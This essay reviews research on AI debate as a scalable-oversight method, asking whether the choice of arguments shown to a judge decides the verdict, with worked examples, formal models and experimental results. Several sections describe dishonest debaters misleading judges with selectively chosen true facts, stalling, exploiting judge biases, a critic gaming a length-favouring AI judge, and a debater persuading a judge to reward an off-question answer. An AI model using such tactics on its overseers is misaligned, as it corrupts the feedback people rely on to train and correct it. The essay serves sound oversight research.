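# Does the selection of arguments shown to human judges decide the verdict in AI debate?

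## How AI debate works and where arguments get selected

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for a person, who could not reliably settle the question alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and most later work follows its outline.

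The motive for AI debate comes from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they cannot, training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, meaning how to give accurate feedback on work that the supervisor could neither do nor check.

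Debate is one proposed answer, because each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, and a person who would never have found a flaw may still recognise it once it is pointed out. The judge's choice, called the verdict, becomes the reward signal in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model this way, with a weaker AI model as judge. One player solved a mathematics problem and the other criticised the solution. The researchers sampled the judge eight times on each exchange and rewarded each player with its share of the votes, so a solution with six votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Anything that sways the verdict therefore also shapes the trained system. If judges favour the side with the better-chosen arguments, training will produce systems that are good at choosing arguments, and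 it is an open question how far that makes them truthful.

### Transcript, argument pool and consultancy

The transcript, the full set of arguments and replies that the judge sees in one debate, is usually short. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, human debaters argued before human judges about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of the story in one round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters with both human and AI judges and capped the whole transcript at 900 words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI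 Models Do Not*, allowed each AI debater three turns of 100 words.

The argument pool is everything relevant that someone could say on the question. Nobody lists the whole pool, which would be impossible for most questions. Irving and colleagues describe it as a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show to a person, through which a single debate follows one path. Selection is any process that determines which arguments from the pool reach the judge. An early experiment described in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) illustrates the difference. The pool was a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which two AI debaters took turns revealing.

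Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system (or, in some experiments, a person) argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge may question the consultant. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed this version as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a single expert may be misleading the judge and has no opponent. The comparison somewhat favors debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this kind of consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and they add an "open" version in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

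### The points of selection

Selection begins before the debate, when someone phrases the question and chooses which answers compete. Michael and colleagues set the correct answer against the wrong one that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor. In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues generally drew the wrong answer at random from the remaining options, which will often leave the false side with fewer plausible arguments. Loose phrasing also gives debaters something to argue about. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to object that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. This objection occasionally won some of the AI judge's votes, but rarely a majority.

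The debaters then choose what to say within a limit on words and turns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater who makes only true claims in support of the right answer still decides which true claims to present, how to frame them and when to disclose them. In the detective-story debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, both AI debaters worked from the same story, but each opened with facts preselected to favour its own side, and the human judges learned about the case from those two openings. Debaters also omit some arguments simply because they debate poorly. When the human judges of Michael and colleagues reached a wrong verdict in a debate between humans, the debater for the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence 46% of the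 time.

The word limit affects who wins. When Kenton and colleagues first ran their training without one for the critic, its critiques kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem, because the AI judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

Some experiments put a further filter between debater and judge. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N candidate arguments and the judge sees only the one rated most persuasive. Khan and colleagues went up to 16 candidates, with another model doing the rating. Researchers use the technique as a cheap stand-in for training, which likewise makes persuasive arguments more common. The research group Arcadia Alignment has studied it with AI judges on pools of 50 candidate solutions, and the arithmetic shows how strong a filter it is. Rank a pool of M candidates from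 1 (least persuasive) to M (most persuasive), draw N of them with replacement and keep the best. The candidate of rank r goes forward with probability

(r/M)ᴺ − ((r − 1)/M)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that everything drawn ranks below r. With 50 candidates and ten draws, the top candidate's chance of being selected rises from 2% to about 18%. The lower half of the pool has a combined chance of roughly one in a thousand.

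Speaking order determines which arguments get an answer. If the debaters write at the same time, neither can respond to the other until the next round. If they alternate, the second debater can reply immediately and may also make a closing point that goes unanswered. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges tend to favour the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues, testing AI judges in 2024, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two arrangements.

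A judge who can ask questions also helps select the arguments. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges wrote comments and questions to the debaters and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their mind, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. AI judges seem to gain little from asking questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests and left the questions out.

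Finally, the format may require someone to choose which sub-claim to debate. In a recursive debate, the dispute narrows to one sub-claim at a time, and whoever picks the sub-claim decides which part of the case the judge will examine. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) described a different set-up, in which the debate is one linear conversation and the judge evaluates all of it.

### Flip rate, direction and accuracy

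The claim that selection "matters" could be about flip rate, direction or accuracy. The flip rate is how often the verdict on the same question changes when the judge sees a different selection of arguments. Direction is whether those changes favour a particular side, such as the side that speaks last. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct.

The flip rate can be high even when average accuracy doesn't change. Two ways of selecting arguments could each lead to the right verdict on 70% of questions, but on different questions, so many individual verdicts would depend on which one the experimenters used. A shift towards one side doesn't always do harm either, since that side may be right. In a study with human judges by Liu and colleagues, manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, even though the story evidence was unchanged. The researchers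 gave the rhetoric to the true side as often as to the false side, so a single accuracy figure for all the debates could have hidden most of the effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has ten relevant arguments. Six support the true answer, with weights of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and four support the false answer, with a weight of 3 each. The judge adds up the weights of the arguments shown for each side and picks the side with the larger total.

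| What the judge sees | Total for the true answer | Total for the false answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 14 | 12 | True |
| Each side's best argument | 5 | 3 | True |
| Each side's best two | 7 | 6 | True |
| Each side's best three | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Each side's best four | 11 | 12 | False |
| A lone adviser for the false answer | 0 | 3 or more | False |

The true answer has one strong argument and several weak ones, while the false answer has four of middling strength. A very short debate therefore favors the true answer. As each side is allowed more arguments, the false answer catches up, and at four each it wins. At five each, the false side has nothing to add, so the true answer leads again, 13 to 12. In this example, longer debates are not steadily better, and the false answer wins at four arguments each even though nobody has lied and both sides have shown their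 best arguments.

Now let chance do the selecting and show the judge three of the ten arguments. There are 120 possible draws. Truth wins 64 of them, falsehood wins 40 and 16 are ties. The count is easy to check:

- In 20 draws all three arguments support the true answer, and truth wins.
- In 60 draws exactly one argument supports the false answer. Truth wins 44 of these. The other 16 are ties, because a 2 and a 1 together equal a 3.
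- In 40 draws at least two arguments support the false answer. Falsehood wins them all, since two 3s outweigh even the 5.

Two independent draws produce opposite winners about 36% of the time, if ties do not count as flips. More draws favour the true answer than the false one, 64 to 40. If a coin toss settles the ties, the judge is right 60% of the time, compared with 100% when shown the whole pool. Random selection is unbiased, but here it does much worse than a debate in which two partisans each show their best two arguments.

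Consultancy does worse again. A lone adviser always wins, whether arguing for the true answer or the false one, because the judge hears no opposing argument. A judge who meets each kind of adviser half of the time will be right half of the time, and the verdict flips whenever the adviser changes.

The example has no rebuttal, although an opponent could show that one of the 3s rests on a mistake and reduce its weight to zero. It also treats arguments as separate weights, but real arguments interact. The four 3s might be one point phrased four ways, in which case they should not add up to 12, or they might share a premise, so that a single reply answers them all. The judge in the example also doesn't allow for missing arguments. A more careful judge would notice that a lone adviser has offered nothing for the other side, and would discount the adviser's case accordingly.

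*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formally models debates in which the debaters can only point to elementary features of the world. It shows that these debates promote the truth if there is time for all the relevant arguments. For some kinds of question, such as those where the arguments provide statistically independent evidence, debates come close to promoting the truth well before every argument has been made. On other questions, debaters have a reason to stall, confuse the judge or exploit the judge's biases.

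### Three views

Researchers hold three broad views on how far selection decides the verdict. The first is that whoever controls the selection largely controls the verdict, because judges weigh what they are shown. The second, which goes back to Irving and colleagues, is that an opponent makes selection harmless, because each debater can win by supplying whatever damaging argument the other has left out. The third is that the effect of selection depends on the protocol's rules, which constrain what the debaters may do and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. This view fits the theoretical work that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues.

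## The view that the verdict follows the selection

According to this view, selection can decide the verdict even when the judge hears only true statements and weighs them correctly. Suppose twenty facts bear on a question, ten for each answer, and each fact on its own doubles the odds of the answer it supports. A judge who starts at 50% and sees all twenty stays there, because the facts cancel out. If the judge sees only five facts, all supporting the first answer, the odds for that answer rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. With five facts supporting the second answer instead, the probability of the first falls to 3%.

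There are 15,504 ways to choose five facts from twenty, and more than 75 million ways to choose five from a hundred. A human advocate tries a handful of them. A capable AI system could generate a great many, predict how the judge would respond to each and present the one it expects to work best. The judge would never see this search, and would have no more time to read as the system improved. Persuasion research gives this view some support. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (Techdirt, 2026) describes experiments in which the AI systems had an advantage mainly because they supplied more information faster, although each listener in those experiments faced a single persuader and no opponent.

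### A model with an opponent

Selection can still decide the outcome when there is an opponent. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey describe the world as an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debate runs as follows:

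1. Both debaters see every feature of the world. Each announces an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then alternate, and each turn reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet.
3. After N turns each, the judge forms a belief b. This is the average value of f over all the worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by how probable the judge considered each world beforehand.
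4. The debater whose answer is closer to b wins. Debater 1 receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that amount.

Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the model because, they argue, an opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it and penalise the liar. They also assume that the judge starts with correct probabilities and calculates without error. The judge's only remaining weaknesses are that it sees at most 2N features and that it ignores why a debater chose to reveal each one. This second weakness builds selection neglect into the formula for b.

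Any change in b helps one debater and hurts the other, so one always pushes b up and the other pushes it down. To work out when the final belief will be wrong, let L be the final belief under best play when the debater pushing up speaks first, and H the final belief when that debater speaks second. Speaking second is never a disadvantage in this game, so L is at most H.

Because the order is random, each debater does best by announcing an answer a that minimizes |a − L| + |a − H|, its combined distance to the two ends. The answers that minimize this sum are exactly those from L to H, so the winning answer can lie anywhere in that range, and the largest possible error is the distance from the truth to the farther end. The debate is certain to produce the truth only if L and H both equal the true value of f.

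### A lamp with four switches

For example, a lamp with four switches in series lights only if all four are on. The judge thinks each switch is as likely to be on as off, but all four are on. One debater answers "lit", the other answers "dark", and each has two turns.

The judge starts with a belief of 1/16 that the lamp is lit. The honest debater reveals two switches that are on, which raises the belief to 1/4. The dishonest debater mentions the colour of the lampshade and the make of the bulb, which doesn't change the belief. Since 1/4 is closer to 0 than to 1, "dark" wins. With three turns each, the belief would reach 1/2 and a coin toss would decide the verdict. With four, the belief would reach 1.

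If any switch is off, the same rules lead to the right verdict, because the honest debater can prove in a single turn that the lamp is dark. The two-turn debate is therefore right in fifteen of the sixteen equally likely arrangements, an accuracy of 94%, and wrong in the one where the lamp is lit. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, since one side needs a longer argument than the other.

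A shrewder judge could reason that the debater for "dark" would have revealed an off switch if there were one, and so treat two turns spent on the lampshade and the bulb as strong evidence that the lamp is lit. The judge in the model doesn't make this inference, so applying the result to human judges requires assuming that they often fail to make it too.

Now suppose the lamp is rewired like a stairway light, so that flipping any switch turns it on or off. It is lit when an odd number of switches are up. The judge knows that each switch is up only 5% of the time. In this house all four happen to be up, so the lamp is dark.

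| Switches revealed to be up | Judge's belief that the lamp is lit |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| One | 86% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 95% |
| All four | 0% |

At every stage the judge assumes that the switches still hidden are probably down, so each newly revealed switch is a surprise. With one turn each, whoever speaks second wins. If the debater for "lit" speaks second, the judge ends 86% confident in "lit", because either the opponent has already revealed a switch or the debater for "lit" now reveals one. If the debater for "dark" speaks second, they can reveal a second switch to cancel the first or, if none has been revealed, make an irrelevant remark that leaves the judge at 17%. The last speaker still wins with two or three turns each, because they can choose whether the number of revealed switches is odd or even. Only with four turns each can the honest debater reveal every switch without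 help, and then they win whichever side speaks first.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check based on this pattern. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth, because the worst error is always at least half the gap between L and H. In the one-turn version of the stairway lamp, the gap runs from 17% to 86%, so reversing the order would reveal a possible error of at least 35 percentage points. The actual worst error is 86 points.

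These are extreme cases. The judge expects to find all four switches up about six times in a million. When all four are down, as they are 81% of the time, the truth wins whoever speaks first. But this assumes that the judge's expectations are correct, and Kovařík and Carey warn that with a biased judge such failures might become the norm.

### When truth-telling wins

The truth always wins on any question that depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 features, this guarantee fails. The error can then be as large as 1 in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2. It does so for the stairway lamp if the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A single hidden switch then keeps the judge's belief at exactly 50% in every possible world, and the debater with the false answer can always keep one hidden.

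A dishonest debater can add to the relevant features, so counting them doesn't settle how long a debate must be in practice. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. For the lamp, the problem might be a blown fuse and the fix a bypass around it. As long as nobody mentions either, the two possibilities cancel and the judge's belief is unaffected. Once the dishonest debater reveals the blown fuse, the belief drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to point out the bypass. If the bypass has several parts that each take a turn to establish, answering that one remark takes several turns. A dishonest debater with enough such problems to reveal can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

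Truth-telling does better when the arguments are statistically independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. It helps here to express beliefs as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent argument then adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, so the judge's final position is

starting log-odds + strongest N arguments for − strongest N arguments against.

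Each side plays its strongest arguments whatever the other does, so the order of speaking no longer matters, and L and H coincide. The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the total weight of the unused arguments on one side minus the total on the other. The judge can therefore be exactly right after a short debate if the two totals are equal.

The earlier example with ten weighted arguments works this way. After each side had given its best argument, each side's unused arguments had a total weight of 9, so the true side's lead was the same as in the whole pool. After each side had given four, only the true side had arguments left, and leaving them out was enough to reverse the verdict.

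If both sides present their strongest arguments first, the judge can also tell when to stop. A debater's later arguments will be no stronger than their most recent one, so further turns cannot change the verdict once the losing side could not catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last. Stopping then saves time but doesn't make the verdict more accurate than that of the full N-turn debate.

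The mathematics therefore supports the view that selection can decide the verdict when the relevant facts outnumber the turns and the meaning of one fact depends on others still hidden. Many of the questions people would want to use AI debate for are of this kind. For example, whether a large piece of software is secure depends on a long list of conditions that must all hold, like the switches in series. The model gives the view less support for questions that resemble a list of separate pros and cons.

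### Arguments that leave the question behind

Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge is trying to answer the question. Collman (2021), in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, disputes this for debates with free-text answers. He argues that a consequentialist judge, who assesses choices by their results, is deciding which verdict would be best for the world, whatever the instructions say. That verdict may have little to do with the question.

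In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob describes a practical way of reducing the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that rewarding this output would be best for the world. A judge who accepts Bob's argument has a reason to choose him, because the verdict is a training signal that will lead to more outputs of the same kind. Bob could say "4" and then add his plan, but if answers have a maximum length, answering the question leaves less room for something more valuable. The best use of the space will usually be the same whatever the question.

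Collman says that this would happen even if the judge came to believe only true statements and nobody manipulated them. The selection is broader than in the lamp example, where the debaters chose among facts about the lamp, because Bob chooses among all the facts that a judge might care about. Collman expects systems to change gradually, first clarifying and extending the question and only later ignoring it. He was more than 99% confident that the problem exists under optimal play with consequentialist judges, and about 70% confident that he had not missed a trivial fix and that developers could not safely ignore the problem.

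Collman considered several remedies. The developers could discard the output of every debate that a human judges and keep only the verdict as feedback, but Bob could still argue for the value of the feedback. They could look for a judge who follows rules regardless of consequences. But a debater might talk such a person out of following them, and Collman doubts that anyone would want a system built on the values of a judge who could never be persuaded to break them. They could also add a third AI system to argue for sticking to the rules. But if a persuasive argument for that existed, good debaters would already have anticipated it and answered the question directly.

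He thinks the remedy that works in practice is to allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, though this makes the system much less useful. The same restriction limits what the existing evidence can show about his argument. Michael and colleagues, for instance, gave their human judges two fixed answers to choose between, so their debaters could not win by answering a different question.

One reader objected in the comments under the post that the judge has already read both answers and can act on Bob's plan while still marking "4" as correct. Collman agreed, but said the incentive comes entirely from the effect on future training. He compared the judge to someone in a burning building who asks two advisers when to have lunch. One suggests one o'clock and the other points out the fire. Almost anyone would reward the second adviser, he argued, in order to hear about the next fire too.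 He accepted that if the training signal had been the debaters' only persuasive reason for ignoring the question, they would probably go back to answering it once they knew training was over.

The same reader also argued that there is no problem if choosing Bob's answer really is best for the world, and that if it is harmful and people can see that in advance, a rational judge will see it too and decline. So the argument seems to need a judge who is irrational or open to manipulation. Collman largely accepted this. He said he had never assumed perfectly rational judges, and that every human has inconsistencies a strong debater could exploit. But he thought that if a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, an observer can no longer treat ignoring the question as a sign that something has gone wrong. Adding a supervisor over the judge would only require the debater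 to persuade two people.

Another commenter thought the argument too optimistic, saying that extreme optimisation against a human mind would be more likely to disable the judge or produce a plan with a hidden flaw than to yield anything useful. Collman considered the more exotic outcomes much less likely when the judge sees only about 1,000 characters from each debater at a time. His own claim was about what happens when debate otherwise works as intended.

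The dilemma seems to me to weaken the original claim considerably. The remaining problem is that nobody can tell whether a judge broke the rules for a good reason or because a debater talked them into it.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

A disagreement about how far human judgment can be trusted underlies these arguments. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by surveying their disagreements, each raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly he rejected the other's claims. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach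 of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving's optimism has limits. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded that June, he said he expected a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The selection view is most worrying after the shift, when a judge could no longer notice without help that something important was missing.

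### Predictions

If the view is right, flip rates should be high even when every argument shown is true, and reversing the order of the speakers should also change many verdicts. Both effects should be largest when a question involves many interdependent facts and the debate has few turns, and smallest when each side has a short list of separate points. A low flip rate in the first case would be strong evidence against the view.

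On this view, the true answer should also have no reliable advantage. Which side wins should depend more on the number of turns, the speaking order and how many steps each case needs than on which answer is correct. Average accuracy is a poor test of this, since debate can produce the right verdict 94% of the time and still fail on every question of one type. Experimenters would need to report separately how often the true answer wins when it is the harder one to argue.

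The last prediction is that verdicts become less accurate as debaters improve. A weak debater picks arguments almost at random and sometimes helps the other side by accident, while a strong one finds the most misleading selection of true arguments. This is the least secure of the predictions. Kovařík and Carey analyse only debaters who play optimally, so their model gives no comparison with weaker ones. A stronger honest debater would also be better at choosing what to reveal, so accuracy would fall only if skill helped the side with the false answer more than the side with the true one.

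## The view that an opponent makes selection harmless

In a debate, an AI system that searches for the most misleading selection of facts faces an opponent that can search just as well. The second view is that, in a well-played debate, the opponent should point out any omission that would change the verdict, because it gains by doing so. Irving and colleagues made this case for AI systems in 2018. Economists had already studied the same idea in litigants and other interested parties, and their results show more clearly when it fails.

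### One path through a tree of arguments

The 2018 proposal uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice has no answer and resigns. Neither of them mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers.

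To see why the judge might safely do without those points, picture every debate the two could have had as a tree. At each fork one debater has to speak, and each branch is something that debater could say. At the tip of each branch the judge would declare a winner. The value of an opening answer can then be worked out backwards:

1. Mark each tip with the debater who would win there.
2. Go back to the last fork. If any branch leads to a tip that the speaker wins, mark the fork as a win for the speaker. If none does, mark it as a win for the opponent.
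3. Do the same for the fork before it, and so on back to the opening answers.

Two perfect debaters choose a winning branch whenever they have one, so the single path they follow has the same winner that a search of the whole tree would find. If Alaska's summers had been a winning reply for Alice, she would have used them instead of the passport. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a beginner who cannot judge a single move can still learn something about the opening by seeing which of two strong players wins.

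The argument depends on some unusual rules. A debater who drops one line of argument for another loses, so Alice could not have answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others go unanswered. The judge also doesn't stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, because a judge who had stopped after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska.

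The tree shows only what the judge would conclude after hearing the best arguments from both sides. For that conclusion to be true, Irving and colleagues also need it to be harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game. They treat this as an empirical question and illustrate it with a photograph that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle in the picture contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the surrounding picture, until Alice can expose one by revealing a single pixel.

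The honest player usually won in informal games at OpenAI. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, are wary of drawing strong conclusions from this, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, a difficulty an AI debater might not have.

### The complexity result

The most precise support for the view comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single adviser supplies a proof for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. If two debaters alternate for a polynomial number of turns, it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with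 a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

The stairway lamp example shows where the extra power comes from. The lamp is lit when an odd number of its switches are up. Suppose it has 1,024 switches. If the debaters can reveal only one switch per turn, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, the honest debater may need 1,024 turns to be certain of winning. Now suppose the debaters can also make claims about whole groups of switches, and the lamp is dark but the liar says it is lit.

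1. The liar has to say, for each half of the row, whether an odd or an even number of switches are up. One claim must be "odd" and the other "even", or the total would not be odd. Since the true total is even, exactly one of the claims is false.
2. The honest debater names the false half, and both sides drop the other.
3. The liar divides the disputed half in two and makes a claim about each part. The honest debater again names the false one.
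4. After ten divisions a single switch remains. The judge looks at it and sees that the liar described it wrongly.

If the honest debater has to defend "dark" instead, all the claims are true and the liar gains nothing by disputing any of them. Either way, the judge checks one of the 1,024 switches, chosen by the debaters, and gets the right answer. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a very large number. Alice states a total for each half of the range, Bob says which total is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

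In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debater offers a few facts and the judge has to guess the rest, whereas here a debater makes a claim about all the facts and the opponent chooses where to test it. A misleading sample of true facts doesn't help a lying debater, because the claim also covers the facts left out of the sample.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to read. In their procedure, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, which give the step's result and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number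 of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Bob alone chooses which step the judge sees, but this does no harm because Alice has already committed to all the others.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always find the false half or the faulty step. The judge may be slow but never makes a mistake. The 2018 theorem also allows the designer to choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a human judge is limited to the abilities they already have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they cannot inspect. Limited debaters face obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol to deal with this problem.

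Many practical questions also lack a clear sequence of steps. Deciding whether to take a job, for example, requires combining several kinds of evidence, but a debate examines only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but are not sure it gives the right result in general.

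### The handwritten-digit experiment

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits tests selection directly. The images came from MNIST, a standard dataset for testing classifiers. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both could reveal any non-black pixel but could not misreport one, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a classifier, on pixels chosen at random. It therefore neglected selection completely, treating any set of pixels as a random sample. Each debater chose its moves by simulating 10,000 continuations and using the judge to score the outcomes, so both played close to their best.

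| Pixels shown | Random selection | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the AI judge's accuracy. The judge did better than with a random sample, even though an adversary chose half of the pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than a lie. A random sample also includes many uninformative pixels, while an honest debater chooses informative ones.

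The last column, which gives the paper's headline results, is not quite comparable with the first. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two when the liar had named a digit in advance. The researchers offset some of this advantage by trying all nine possible lies on each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them worked. The middle column is a safer comparison because the judge again chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. There, debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 12 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

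Making the liar name a digit also made the order of play matter less. In the four-pixel game without that rule, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With the rule, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign, and by that test the game was much less trustworthy without the rule. Both versions had an opponent, so the difference came from making the liar commit to a claim that the opponent could attack.

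The liar's remaining successes were mostly with the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 may be a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the rules kept the honest debater from showing one. An opponent cannot correct an omission if the debate's format excludes the missing fact.

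I think this is good evidence that competition can make up for a judge who ignores how the evidence was chosen. But it is weak evidence about debates in words, because pixels need no interpretation, nobody can frame them misleadingly, and the judge had no opinions about the image beforehand. The experiment also compared debate with random selection rather than with a lone adviser, so it doesn't measure how much the liar would have misled the judge without an opponent.

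### Competing advocates in economics

Economists usually assume that advocates can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision maker will learn everything relevant from such advocates. This can happen even without competition. Suppose a seller can prove how good a product is, and buyers assume the worst about anything the seller doesn't prove. The seller of the best product will then prove its quality. Buyers now know that a silent seller has at most the second-best product, so the seller of that one also gains by proving its quality, and so on down the scale. This works only if buyers know what the seller could have disclosed and what the seller's interests are.

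Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out all the information if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can replace the decision maker's scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to a later summary of their result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate on a yes-or-no question meets this condition because one debater always argues for the truth. If there are many possible answers and both debaters defend wrong ones, neither wants the truth known. The 2018 proposal partly remedies this by letting the debaters choose their own answers, so either could have opened with the right one.

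Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, consider a jury whose prior beliefs favour one side. Litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only a selection of it, which the jury mistakes for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

A simple case shows how two biased selections can cancel. The dispute is about a coin whose chance of landing heads is p. Each toss costs an amount c. One litigant shows the jury only heads, h of them, and the other shows only tails, t of them. The jury estimates the chance of heads as h/(h + t), and each litigant values a shift in that estimate equally, at V. One litigant has to toss the coin 1/p times on average to get a head, so a head costs c/p, and by the same reasoning a tail costs c/(1 − p). Each keeps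 tossing until one more useful result is worth exactly what it costs:

Vt/(h + t)² = c/p and Vh/(h + t)² = c/(1 − p).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives h/t = p/(1 − p), which makes the jury's estimate h/(h + t) equal to p. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the jury sees three heads for every two tails and estimates 60%. The true side has more to show because its evidence is easier to find.

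This cancellation is easily disrupted. If the litigant who wants heads cares twice as much about the outcome, the jury sees three heads for every tail and puts the chance of heads at 75%. An equal limit on what each side may show can leave the jury with no information about the coin. If tossing is so easy that both litigants reach the limit, the jury sees as many heads as tails whatever the coin is like. AI debates usually have equal word limits, and an AI debater can search for arguments easily, so the debater defending the true answer would have to win on the quality of its arguments rather than their number.

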